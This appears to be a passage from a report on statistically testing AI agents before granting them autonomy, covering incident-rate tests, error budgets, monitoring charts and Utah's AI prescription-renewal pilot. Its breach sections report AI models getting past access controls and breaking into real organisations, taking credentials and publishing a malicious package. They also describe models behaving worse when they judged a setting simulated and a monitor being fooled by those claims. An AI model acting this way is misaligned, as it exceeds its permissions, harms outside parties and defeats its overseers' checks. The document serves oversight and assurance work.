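The operator can check that assumption by having two people grade the same items. In another example from *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, two graders agree on 90 of 100 items, passing 85 and failing five. Each also fails five items that the other passes, so each catches only half of what the other catches. If they miss defects independently, each has a d of about 50%, and the 100 items contain about 20 defects, including about five that both graders missed.

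Independence is a strong assumption here. Graders who overlook the same kinds of defect will agree more, which makes them look better than they are. Detectors that look for different things will agree less and look worse than they are. Taneja and Weber cite a study by the security team at OpenClaw, an agent project with a public registry of add-ons. Any two of the registry's three scanners shared at most 10.4% of their combined detections, and 81.9% of the flagged add-ons were flagged by only one scanner. The team explains that each scanner looks for a different kind of risk, whereas the same arithmetic would suggest that the scanners miss nearly everything.

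### Breaches that took months to surface

In June 2026, OpenAI was training and testing an unreleased model on research questions, including one about government spending on medicines for skin conditions. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that on 18 June the model got past access restrictions on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. According to OpenAI's statement, reported in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the model ran commands on the service, retrieved internal files and credentials, and wrote files. It did not access individual patients' records.

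OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August, 54 days later, and notified the Australian government on 10 September. The government's own systems had not detected it either, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that an investigation will examine why. OpenAI apologised for the access and for its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

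Suppose OpenAI had given this agent a 30-day qualification test from 15 June to 14 July. The agent broke into the Medicare portal on the fourth day, but on the last day the record would still have shown no breach there. The 60-day follow-up considered earlier for the library agent would have been just long enough to include the breach's discovery, but only by luck. OpenAI looked for breaches because its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. Without that attack, the breach might have stayed hidden for longer.

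Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, began its own review after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports the findings from 141,006 test runs. In these tests, Claude had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions said that Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, and Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations.

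The earliest of these breaches dated from April, and Anthropic found them on 24 July, at least 85 days later. A 30-day test in April would have appeared free of breaches both when it ended and after a 60-day follow-up. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

Anthropic later reported that its review had missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. In August it found a fourth breach among them, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude read the 9.2 million that were flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

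The wider search is reassuring, but it has the same limit as a test with planted faults. It found all four known incidents, which rules out only detection rates below 47% at 95% confidence, and the people who designed the search already knew about all four.

The breaches by the OpenAI and Anthropic models show that a follow-up period based on past delays can be too short. Undiscovered incidents don't appear in the statistics on delays, so a period long enough to discover 90% of the known incidents may be long enough to discover only a much smaller share of all incidents. The models were running without the full safeguards of the public products, so these breaches don't show how often agents would do such things in ordinary use.

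An operator might try to fill gaps in the incident record by estimating the model's accuracy from the probabilities it attaches to its predictions, a method Solozobov describes. This works as long as predictions made with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. But changes that make a model less accurate often make its confidence less reliable too, and the method then tends to overestimate accuracy.

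Detection may also be worst for the most serious incidents. Anthropic tested whether new monitoring programs, which look for sabotage and recklessness in a model's written reasoning, would have caught the breaches. They would have missed the one that worried Anthropic most, in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. The monitor treated the incident as harmless because the model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. An operator with an average d of 90% could therefore miss most of the serious incidents.

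### When the reviewer earns the clean record

As with the cluster agent's 22 successful changes, a clean record under supervision may be partly due to the supervisor catching mistakes. Suppose 2% of the library agent's proposed updates are bad and the engineers catch 80% of those. About 0.4% of the updates that go through are then bad. If the operator counts only the bad updates that go through, the agent has a 98% chance of passing the 523-trial test, which an agent with a 2% error rate should pass only 5% of the time. After promotion, the engineers would no longer catch bad updates, and the incident rate would rise about fivefold.

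If the record starts only after an engineer has reviewed the agent's proposed updates, it may contain the engineer's corrections instead of the agent's mistakes. Counting every rejection as an incident would also be inaccurate, because engineers sometimes reject good updates. A better approach is to record each proposal before the engineer sees it and have someone else judge it without knowing the engineer's decision, since a judge who knows the decision may repeat it.

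Rejected updates never ran, so the judge has to work out what they would have done. Vehicle engineers have the same problem. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) point out that when a safety monitor brakes and no crash follows, the braking may not have been necessary. They cite Terrosi and colleagues, who recorded simulated drives without a safety monitor and replayed them with one switched on. Schwall and colleagues reconstructed what autonomous vehicles would have done on public roads, including how other road users might have reacted. Such reconstructions depend on how well the model represents the world.

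Reconstruction is easier for the library agent, because the operator can run rejected updates on a copy of the product. This reveals broken builds quickly, but a security flaw may go unnoticed in the copy as easily as in the real product.

The engineers may also handle the difficult updates themselves, in which case even a complete and fairly judged record covers only the easy work. The log should therefore include every task that the agent would face after promotion, with a note of who did it. The operator should also check that rejected actions did not run. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that a review step can record a rejection without blocking the action.

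The most direct remedy is to release a random share of updates without prior review and check them afterwards. If the agent makes 1,000 updates a quarter, the operator could release 150 this way. If all 150 are sound, the operator can rule out an incident rate of 2% without assuming anything about how good the engineers are.

This evidence does not have to cost much. At the unacceptable 2% rate, about three of the 150 updates would be bad, and fixing them would cost $9,000 at the earlier figure of $3,000 each. Skipping 150 reviews at $60 each saves the same amount. If the agent's rate is below 2%, the operator saves money overall.

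A random draw must pick the updates after the agent has proposed them, because if engineers chose, they would naturally release the ones that looked safest. The method also works only where people can reverse a mistake before it does much damage. For other actions, the operator has to rely on recorded proposals and reconstructions, which only partly show how much of a good record is due to the reviewer. The same question arises with the physicians who review AI prescription renewals in Utah.

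### Agents that can tell a test from real use

Every calculation so far assumes that the agent's incident rate will be the same after the test as during it. An agent that behaves differently when it recognises a test breaks this assumption. An agent that makes bad updates 0.5% of the time under test and 3% of the time otherwise has a 95% chance of passing the 523-trial test. A longer test wouldn't help, because the operator would only measure the 0.5% rate more precisely.

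While investigating its breaches, Anthropic measured how much models' behaviour depended on whether the setting seemed real. The researchers restarted Claude Mythos 5 from points partway through its run and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model more often acknowledged that it might do real harm, but acted much the same way. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

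The earlier part of the run also affected how the model interpreted the evidence. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 one piece of output at a time, without the earlier context, the copies were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. Anthropic describes the model's reasoning in the original run as biased toward interpretations that justified continuing with the task.

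In a simulated version of the same scenario, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time, and only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. Because they were right, Anthropic is cautious about what this implies for real systems.

The usual worry is that an agent will behave better when it recognises a test. Here the models behaved worse while describing their surroundings as unreal, so a test can also make an agent look more dangerous than it would be in use. Either error makes the measured incident rate a poor predictor of the rate after promotion.

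Asking the agent doesn't settle whether it noticed the test. In July, Anthropic said that Claude had believed it was in a simulation. Anthropic later wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said. When the researchers questioned Mythos 5 afterwards, its answers were inconsistent, and it admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see them.

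The operator can at least make the test hard to distinguish from the work that follows, preferably by using real tasks rather than invented ones. The agent may notice its promotion because requests for approval disappear. To prevent this, the operator could keep the approval step and have a program approve the randomly released updates after a similar delay. This removes one obvious clue, but others may remain.

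### What the log leaves out about each failure

A log can contain every failure and still mislead an assessor if it doesn't record the type of each one. Salako and Muhammad studied this problem in autonomous vehicles, where a safety monitor repeatedly either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening when there is no danger (a false alarm) or by allowing a dangerous manoeuvre (a miss), but some logs record only that it failed.

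The calculations use conservative Bayesian inference, the worst-case method described earlier. In one example, an assessor starts out 90% confident that the monitor fails in no more than about one decision in nine billion, and needs 95% confidence in a somewhat looser limit. As long as the monitor never fails, it makes no difference whether the log can distinguish the two kinds of failure.

Suppose the assessor reaches 95% confidence in the monitor after about 900 billion clean decisions, and then the monitor fails. If the assessor ignores the kind of failure, roughly 10 billion more clean decisions restore the lost confidence. If the assessor takes the kind of failure into account, it takes about 10 trillion more. Under a weaker starting assumption, no amount of clean operation is enough.

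Suppose a good library agent has incidents in 0.1% of its updates and a bad one has them in 2%. An incident of unknown kind is 20 times as likely with the bad agent, so, as before, it offsets the evidence from about 156 clean updates.

Suppose the log shows that the incident was a security flaw. The operator knows only that such flaws make up at least a tenth of a good agent's incidents, so a good agent might cause one in as few as 0.01% of updates. In the worst case, nearly all of the bad agent's incidents are security flaws. The bad agent is then about 200 times as likely as a good one to cause a security flaw in a given update, and the flaw cancels the evidence from about 276 clean updates. If, for all the operator knows, a good agent never causes security flaws, a single one may prove that the agent isn't good, and no later clean run can change that.

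Salako and Muhammad show that a worst-case method doesn't make up for not knowing whether each failure was a false alarm or a miss. The calculation treats all failures as alike, so it leaves out the worst case. They recommend calculating the confidence for every possible combination of kinds and using the lowest result. For two unlabelled failures, the combinations are two false alarms, two misses, and one of each.

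The study assumes that the log records every failure and that every label is correct. Real logs can miss failures and contain incorrect labels, so the error could be larger in practice.

More detailed records let people classify failures later. In an American field trial of vehicle warning systems that Salako and Muhammad cite, equipment recorded video and took data ten times a second, and analysts afterwards sorted the warnings into valid, false and missed. For the library agent, the operator could keep each package, the agent's version and the results of all automatic checks. If engineers discovered months later that a package contained malicious code, they could find every update that installed it.

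### Counting near misses

Salako and Muhammad also leave out near misses, which are events that could have become incidents but didn't. Near misses are more common than incidents, so they can provide evidence when the incident record is still empty.

Whether a near miss should count against the agent depends on what prevented the incident. Bad updates that the engineers rejected should count as incidents, because after promotion the engineers would no longer be there to reject them. If an automatic test had stopped the updates and would stay in place after promotion, they would still be near misses.

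To forecast incidents from near misses, the operator needs to know how often bad updates get past the automatic test. Suppose the test stops 20 bad updates in 1,000 proposals. If one bad update in 50 gets past it, the operator should expect an incident in about 0.04% of proposals. If one in five does, the figure is about 0.5%. The operator can't tell which rate is right from a clean record, but can find out by planting faulty updates and counting how many get through.

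The main objection to counting near misses is that they may not predict severe events, because the two can have different causes. The library agent's failed builds might come from mismatched version numbers, while a malicious package gets in because the agent trusts the wrong source. Fixing the version numbers would greatly reduce the count of near misses without making a malicious package any less likely. The count may also rise only because people have started reporting more carefully.

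Anthropic had seen milder forms of the same behaviour before. An earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, had searched for users' credentials through low-level access to running programs, and Claude Fable 5 had found justifications for price-fixing in a business test. These incidents were relevant warnings, but Anthropic says its checks before release did not reveal how severe the problem could become.

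The Australian case also included a near miss. OpenAI's review found that its agents had tried and failed to bypass access controls while collecting statistics from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. An attempt like this can justify stopping a test and investigating, even if nobody knows how often such attempts succeed. Finding no near misses is much weaker evidence, because poor monitoring can miss them as well as incidents.

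## After the test: new versions, repeated attempts and withdrawal of autonomy

When the library agent passes its test, the operator has evidence about one version of the agent doing one company's work. Agents and their work change often, so the operator has to decide which changes call for a new test, how to count the versions that failed before one passed, and when to withdraw autonomy.

### Which changes need a new test

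Shajari lists changes to an agent that can undermine an earlier authorisation, including a new model, prompt, tool or configuration, new memories and learned skills. Some agents rewrite their own prompts and memory as they work, so an agent can change without anyone releasing a new version.

The setting can change while the agent stays the same. In Shajari's example, an operator approves a trading agent on the assumption that markets will stay within a certain range of volatility. A severe disruption breaks that assumption, so the evidence for letting the agent trade alone no longer applies. The evidence for letting the library agent work alone would similarly no longer apply if its main package source stopped scanning for malware.

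Some changes don't justify another 523 trials. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) asks developers to assess the impact of each proposed change and plan what to verify again. If engineers only change the format of the library agent's logs, it may be enough to check that the agent's updates stay the same. A new model or permission should require a new test. For changes in between, whether to run a new test depends on how sure the operator can be that the new version is no worse.

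### How much of the old record carries over

Regulators already rely on judgements that a new system is at least as safe as the one it replaces. The FDA has a simplified route for medical devices that are substantially equivalent to one already on the market, and French railway law requires changes to leave safety at least as good as before. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) calculated how much confidence in the new system this belief justifies.

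Suppose the operator knows that the old agent's incident rate is p and has confidence c that the new version is no worse. In the worst case, the new version has the old rate if the belief is right and fails every time if it is wrong. Its expected incident rate is then

c·p + (1 − c)

If the old agent's rate was 0.5%, the expected rate for the updated agent before any testing is 1.5% with 99% confidence in the update, and 5.5% with 95% confidence. Even a small doubt about the update therefore adds more to the expected rate than the old rate does.

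A short test removes the most extreme possibility, because an agent that always fails would fail the first trial. Rates just above 2% take longer to rule out. This table applies conservative Bayesian inference, the worst-case method described earlier, to an old agent with a known rate of 0.5%:

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Clean updates needed to be 95% sure its rate is at most 2% |
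|---|---|
| 50% | 194 |
| 80% | 103 |
| 90% | 50 |
| 95% | 0 |

An ordinary test that ignores the old agent needs 149 clean updates. Under this method, an operator who is 50% confident therefore gains nothing from the old record, while one who is 90% confident can skip two-thirds of the test.

Littlewood and colleagues show that reusing the operator's prior for the old agent's rate is optimistic, even when the new version is certain to be no worse. For example, the operator might think that the old agent was equally likely to be faultless or to have a 2% rate. With the same prior for the new version, 149 clean updates bring its expected rate down to 0.09%. But suppose the engineers fixed only some of the faults, so that a 2% rate would have fallen to 0.5%. The remaining faults are harder to detect, because an agent at 0.5% gets through 149 updates without a fault far more often than one at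 2%. The same clean test then leaves an expected rate of 0.16%.

Evidence can also carry over to a new setting. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a vehicle that has driven safely in winter and will now drive in summer. Their assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter and wants to claim that the vehicle fails in at most one driving scenario in 1,000. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the assessor can be 84.4% confident in that claim. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises the figure to 89.9%, about as much as another 120 failure-free summer scenarios would. Further winter driving adds little. The vehicle stays the same throughout, and the study leaves software updates to future work.

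The main objection to applying evidence from before a model update to the updated model is that the update can change behaviour anywhere. Engineers can often trace which functions a patch to an ordinary program affects, but retraining a language model can alter its answers to any question, including ones nobody thought to check. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, warn that repairs to machine-learning systems may only make the failure rate fluctuate. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) argues more generally that uncertainty about the effect of a change often outweighs what engineers knew about the old system.

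High confidence is easier to defend for a change to one tool, or a move to similar work, than for a new model. The grading may also need to be checked again, because an update can change the style of an agent's outputs, which can affect how often an automatic grader is right. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* therefore compares the grader with a more trusted procedure for every new version.

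### Ten versions or a hundred kinds of action

Suppose engineers build ten versions of the library agent, all with an unacceptable 2% incident rate, and test each version on new updates. If each test has a 5% chance of a false promotion, the chance that at least one version passes is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%, even though every test is sound. The same calculation applied to the ten strata earlier.

The risk of a false pass grows with the number of tests. If an agent is unacceptable at a hundred kinds of action, and each has an independent test with a 5% false-pass rate, the agent will pass five tests on average and has a 99.4% chance of passing at least one.

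An operator who knows the number of tests in advance can divide the permitted 5% chance of a false promotion among them. With ten versions, each test gets 0.5% and needs 263 clean updates instead of 149. With a hundred kinds of action, each test gets 0.05% and needs 377. *Bandits via Additive Quantized Representations* (Tavory, Touitou and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach for a program that learns which option to choose. It fixes the times at which a larger model may replace the current one and divides the permitted error among those checks.

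But engineers rarely know which version will be the last. The operator then needs shares that never add up to more than 5%, however long the series continues. One solution is to give version t a share of

5% × 1/[t(t + 1)]

Since 1/[t(t + 1)] equals 1/t − 1/(t + 1), the shares of the first three versions add up to

5% × [(1 − 1/2) + (1/2 − 1/3) + (1/3 − 1/4)] = 5% × (1 − 1/4)

The middle terms cancel, so after t versions the total is 5% × [1 − 1/(t + 1)], which approaches 5% but never reaches it. The chance of any false promotion is at most the sum of the separate chances, whether or not the tests are independent, so it also stays below 5%.

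| Version | Share of the error budget | Clean updates needed to rule out 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 183 |
| 2 | 0.83% | 237 |
| 5 | 0.17% | 317 |
| 10 | 0.045% | 381 |
| 100 | 0.0005% | 605 |

Later versions must pass a stricter test, but the number of clean updates required grows slowly. Version 100 needs only 3.3 times as many as version 1. An operator who checks continuously can apply the same shares by raising the evidence threshold for a pass from 20 to 40 for the first version, 120 for the second and 2,200 for the tenth.

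### An error budget for trading rules

*Can We Stop the Backtest Yet?* (Benhamou, Ohana and colleagues, 2026) applies an error budget to AI agents that propose rules for trading shares. These agents can invent rules much faster than anyone can test them, and some rules will look profitable by luck.

Their protocol records a fingerprint of each rule and deducts a share of the budget before scoring the rule on any new returns. An edited rule counts as a new candidate and needs its own share. Abandoning a rule doesn't restore its share to the budget, because the rule has already had a chance to pass. The protocol then tracks the evidence for each rule with an e-process, the running measure that allows continuous checking.

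Benhamou and colleagues tested the protocol on 24 combinations of assets and calendar rules, such as trading at the turn of the month. They randomly reversed the direction of daily returns so that no rule had a real advantage. Repeated ordinary tests promoted at least one rule in 94.5% of 3,000 simulated histories, while the budgeted protocol promoted none. In another simulation, an agent used past scores to choose which candidates to register and when. False promotions occurred in 1.77% of 3,000 runs, below the 5% limit.

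This protection meant that the protocol could miss a real advantage or take years to detect it. When the researchers gave one rule an advantage worth 14.4% a year before costs, the protocol detected it in 70.1% of simulations, and half of those detections took more than 2,327 trading days, or about nine years. On real returns from 2015 to 2026, the protocol promoted no rules.

The guarantee holds only if researchers fix each rule and its trading costs before scoring it. It covers only rules that never had an advantage. Promoting a rule that was once profitable but has stopped working does not count as a false promotion, so a pass doesn't show that the rule works now.

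Limiting the chance of even one false promotion may be stricter than an operator needs. If a hundred kinds of action are all easy to undo, the operator might prefer to limit the share of promotions that are false. Benhamou and colleagues mention a method for this but do not use it in their main experiment because they want every promotion to be reliable.

### Why a used test set spoils later tests

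The error budget assumes that engineers don't tailor a new version to its test. Suppose a library agent with a 2% incident rate fails on three of 149 test updates. Engineers read the failures and add instructions for those three packages. The next version is then almost certain to pass the same test without an incident, but its rate on other packages is still about 2%. An agent with that rate was supposed to pass only 5% of the time.

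*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* requires a new sample for each version of an agent, drawn after engineers have frozen that version. If they use the results to change the agent, the changed agent needs another sample.

A test set can be reused if the test reveals very little. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) use one test set for a whole series of self-improvements but tell the improving program only which candidate, if any, they promoted. Because the program can still learn from those decisions, the method counts every possible history of decisions and divides the error budget among them, using the same 1/[t(t + 1)] shares for successive rounds.

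With eight candidates in each round, there are 2,304 possible histories that reach round ten with two promotions. Each comparison in that round then has an error limit of about 1 in 490 million, compared with 1 in 17,600 with new test cases. If the library agent's operator used the same limits, ruling out a 2% rate in round ten would take 991 clean cases instead of 484. Reusing the same cases can still require fewer overall, because new sets for all ten rounds would need about 4,100 cases in total. But engineers then can't look at the failures to find out what to fix.

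Sun and colleagues tried this on programs that predict forest type from map data, with a language model proposing up to eight changes in each of 200 rounds. Measured on separate data, up to 20.7% of promotions under other methods were false. Their method made no false promotions, and its final programs performed within 0.04 percentage points of the best alternatives. The guarantee holds only if the test set is a random sample of the real work and no other information leaks out. The experiment covered only one prediction task.

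Even with new test cases, small permitted losses can add up. If each version may be half a percentage point worse than the one before, ten versions could raise the incident rate from 1.5% to 6.5% without breaking any rule. *Evidence-Governed Adoption* guards against this by comparing new versions with a fixed reference version. Its framework requires a separate test to replace the reference and limits the cumulative loss. The framework has been tested in simulations but not on a real agent.

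### Monitoring after promotion

After promotion, the operator needs to notice if the agent gets worse. One way to do this is with a cumulative-sum chart, a running score that rises with each incident, falls with each success, and triggers an alarm when it reaches a level set in advance.

For the library agent, the weights can come from Wald's test, so that each incident adds about 91 points to the score and each clean update subtracts one. The score never falls below zero. Without that floor, 1,000 clean updates would offset about eleven later incidents, and the operator would be slow to notice a decline.

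Suppose the alarm level is 250 and the agent's incident rate has just risen from 0.5% to 2%. The score starts at zero, and the next four incidents come at updates 40, 71, 92 and 153:

| Update | Score just before | Score after the incident |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 91 |
| 71 | 61 | 152 |
| 92 | 132 | 223 |
| 153 | 163 | 254, alarm |

The false-alarm interval is the average number of updates before an alarm if the agent stays at its target rate. The detection delay is the average number between a rise in the rate and the alarm. Both depend on the alarm level, and an exact calculation from a score of zero gives:

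| Alarm level | False-alarm interval at 0.5% | Detection delay at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3,700 updates | 204 updates |
| 250 | 8,100 updates | 260 updates |
| 300 | 18,000 updates | 319 updates |

At 1,000 updates a quarter, a level of 250 gives a false alarm about once every two years and takes a little over three weeks to detect the rise. About five bad updates get through in that time.

These delays assume that someone discovers every incident immediately, which is less likely after promotion than during the test because engineers no longer review each update. If the operator audits a random tenth of updates, the chart still needs 260 audited updates, which takes 2,600 updates in all, about 52 of them bad. Incidents that take 60 days to discover add up to 60 days to the delay.

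### What a pass and monitoring can each guarantee

The qualification test limits the chance of promoting an unacceptable version if its assumptions hold, but it can't show that they do. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as cases where safety assessments made before operation were badly wrong.

Strigini (2025) uses a simple calculation to show how much such doubts matter. Suppose an analysis puts the chance of an accident at one in ten million per mission, but there is a 10% chance that the analysis is wrong and the real figure is one in 100. The overall chance is then about one in 1,000, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the analysis is wrong. Continued operation without surprises gradually reduces that doubt, which a single assessment can't do.

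Monitoring can catch both an agent that was bad from the start and one that became worse. It does not guarantee detection by a fixed date, because the detection delay is only an average, and if it runs long enough it will also raise a false alarm about a good agent.

Monitoring also can't prevent the first failure; it can only limit how many follow. The library agent's score can't reach 250 until the third incident, however close together the incidents are. If the agent installs malicious code in 0.1% of updates, it has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 1,000 updates, and the chart may show nothing unusual beforehand. For an action where one failure is intolerable, the operator has to rely on approval, a guard that blocks the action, or a way to undo it.

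### Rules for withdrawing autonomy

The operator should write the withdrawal rules before promotion, for the same reason as the pass rule. By the time of an alarm, engineers will have got used to working without approvals and may not want them back. Rules for the library agent might be:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| The agent installs malicious code | Require approval for every update immediately |
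| The score reaches 250 | Require approval until the agent passes a new test |
| Engineers install a new model | Require approval until the new version passes |
| The incident log or the audits stop working | Require approval until they work again |

Withdrawal should need less evidence than promotion, and it should take effect before anyone has found the cause of the problem. A mistaken withdrawal usually costs little compared with a missed failure. If the agent needs 198 clean updates to qualify again and each review costs $60, the operator loses about $12,000, while a malicious package left in the product could cost far more.

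The incident rate that loses autonomy should also be higher than the rate that earns it. Suppose an operator used AIP's accuracy mark of 92% in the last 50 verdicts for both decisions. An agent whose true accuracy is 92% would fall below the mark in 37% of windows, so it would keep losing and regaining its autonomy by chance. The library agent's rules avoid this because its test is designed to pass agents with an incident rate of 0.5%, while its chart is designed to detect a rate of 2%.

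An agent between the two rates can pass the test and then repeatedly set off the alarm. At 1%, for example, an agent has a 57.5% chance of passing the 523-trial test, but it would then set off the alarm about every 1,060 updates, or roughly once a quarter. An operator who is content with a 1% rate should choose a higher alarm level. Each test after an alarm should use the next share of the error budget, or the agent will have unlimited chances to pass.

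A withdrawal of autonomy has to apply to actions already under way. In one of Shajari's examples, a trading agent gets permission for an order and queues it, but the agent's trading limit falls before the order goes out. A program that relies only on the earlier permission would still send the order. Shajari's system checks the current permission just before sending and rejects the order if the earlier permission is out of date. Withdrawal can also be partial, such as lowering the agent's trading limit or allowing it only to recommend trades.

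Returning to the last version that passed is often a good response, provided that the setting hasn't changed since its test. However, this restores only the agent and doesn't remove a bad library from products that customers have already installed. During a gradual rollout, several versions may be working at once, so each log entry should include the version responsible.

### Staged release

An operator can grant autonomy in stages instead of moving a system from full supervision to unlimited use in one step. Under staged release, the operator first allows a small amount of autonomous work, and each period without failures justifies a limited further amount. Bishop and colleagues call this confidence bootstrapping and calculate how large each step can be.

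Their calculation starts from the operator's confidence that the system is free of dangerous faults. It then assumes the worst about how often a faulty system would fail, and finds how much further operation has at least a 95% chance of passing without an accident:

| Initial confidence that the system is faultless | Further operation allowed, as a multiple of clean operation so far |
|---|---|
| 92% | 5 |
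| 90% | 3 |
| 82% | 1 |
| 50% | 0.2 |
| 7% | 0.04 |

If the operator is 82% confident that an agent is faultless, then after 100 clean actions the agent may take another 100, then 200, then 400. It passes 1,000 actions after four steps. At 50% confidence, each step adds a fifth of the total so far, and the agent takes 13 steps to pass 1,000. The 95% applies to each step separately. An operator who is 82% confident that the agent is faultless accepts that the chance of an eventual accident may be 18%.

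The amount of operation matters more than the time it takes. Bishop and colleagues describe a fleet of five vehicles that runs for two years without an accident. At a multiple of five, that record allows another 600 vehicle-months, which five vehicles would take ten years to use up. If a factory starts adding ten vehicles a month, the allowance lasts about ten months. Adding three a month for the first year keeps it from falling below 15.4 months. Software can spread much faster than vehicles. If the library agent goes from one team to ten, an allowance that would have lasted a quarter runs out in nine days.

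For complex AI systems, Bishop and colleagues suggest starting instead from a belief that the failure rate is very low, but only for early operation. In their example, a developer is 80% confident that a car causes at most one accident in 100 million kilometres and wants a 90% chance of no accident at each stage. Each new stage can then include up to three times as much driving as the accident-free total so far. One car can drive for a month, then three cars for a month, then nine cars for a month. If those 13 vehicle-months pass without an accident, the nine cars can continue for another 4.3 months.

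The method assumes that neither the system nor its work changes, so a new version would have to restart the process unless the operator could show that it was no worse. One accident also removes all the confidence gained so far. That is reasonable for a vehicle that should have no accidents early on, but even a good library agent makes about one bad update in 200. Its operator could use staged release for severe incidents, such as installing malicious code, and the cumulative-sum chart for the rest.

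## A real case: Utah's staged approval of AI prescription renewals

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can temporarily set aside a state rule so that a company can test an AI product, if the agency that enforces the rule agrees. In October 2025 the office and the state's licensing division signed such an agreement with Doctronic, a company that runs an AI health service. The agreement allows Doctronic's AI to renew prescriptions, at first with a doctor's approval and later without it.

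The AI can renew a medicine for 30, 60 or 90 days if a clinician has already prescribed it. It can't start a new medicine, change a dose or renew controlled substances. Patients prove their identity and photograph the label or pill bottle. The system checks the prescription against a national database and asks about side effects, other medicines and recent changes in health. It then recommends a renewal or passes the case to a doctor.

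### What the state fixed in advance

Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which the parties signed despite its title, divides the pilot into three phases. A second company, Legion Health, has a similar agreement for psychiatric medicines such as antidepressants, as TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* (2026) reported in April. A Utah Department of Commerce summary gives Legion's thresholds.

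| Phase | Doctronic, as signed | Legion Health |
|---|---|---|
| One: a doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy | First 250 patients, no agreement threshold | First 250 requests, over 98% agreement |
| Two: a doctor reviews every renewal afterwards | Next 1,000 patients, no agreement threshold | Next 1,000 requests, over 99% agreement |
| Three: doctors review a sample | 5–10% of renewals each month | Monthly random sample |

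The important promotion comes at the end of phase one, when the AI begins sending renewals to pharmacies before a doctor has seen them.

Doctronic's agreement lists what the company must measure in phase one, including how often the AI approves a request and how often doctors agree with it. But it sets no pass mark for any of these measures, so the state can see the results before deciding whether they are good enough. Pre-registration is meant to prevent this, and Legion's thresholds are a clear improvement.

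Doctronic must report every month on how many renewals the AI accepted and denied, how often doctors agreed, and any complaints. It must also report any patient harm it learns about. The office can amend the testing protocol in writing and can end the agreement at any time, for any reason. The office must also approve the move to phase two, so the system doesn't advance automatically when it reaches 250. This discretion lets the office hold back a system that has met its numbers but looks unsafe, though it would also let the office accept a weak result.

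### 250 of what?

The signed agreement counts the first 250 patients, whatever medicine they take. But Fortune (2026) reported in January that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each category of medicine. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) and Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* also gave the figure as 250 per drug class.

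According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the pilot was originally due to advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but now each group of medicines advances separately after 250 prescriptions in that group. The office gives no date for the change, but the press reports suggest that in January Doctronic was already planning to count this way.

Counting by group is much safer. If one renewal in 20 is for a blood thinner, the first 250 renewals would include only about 12 for blood thinners. Even if doctors agreed with the AI on all 12, the true disagreement rate for blood thinners could be as high as 22%. Under the old count, the AI could still have started renewing blood thinners without prior review.

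Testing medicines by group can still miss a risky one. Doctronic's original list put flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, in the same class as common blood pressure medicines such as amlodipine. A test of 250 renewals in that class might have included hardly any flecainide. The state has since removed flecainide from the list, along with butalbital, an ingredient in a headache medicine.

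### How strict Legion's rules are

To exceed 98% agreement in 250 requests, Legion can have at most four disagreements, because five would give exactly 98%. Similarly, it can have at most nine in the next 1,000. If requests are independent and the disagreement rate is steady, the binomial sum gives these points on the rules' operating characteristic curves:

| True disagreement rate | Passes phase one | Passes phase two, once there | Passes both |
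|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99.1% | 96.9% | 96.0% |
| 1% | 89.2% | 45.7% | 40.8% |
| 1.5% | 67.8% | 6.8% | 4.6% |
| 2% | 43.9% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 3% | 12.8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 4% | 2.7% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

Together the two rules make a good test, because they would pass 96% of systems with a disagreement rate of 0.5% and fewer than 5% of those with a rate of 1.5%. Most of this ability to tell the two kinds of system apart comes from the 1,000 requests in phase two.

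However, the AI starts sending prescriptions without prior review after phase one alone. A system that just passes that phase, with four disagreements in 250 requests, could have a true disagreement rate of up to 3.6% at 95% confidence. The upper bound is 1.6% at the pass mark for phase two, which is nine disagreements in 1,000. To rule out a 2% rate before ending prior review, the state would need 456 requests instead of 250 if it still allowed four disagreements.

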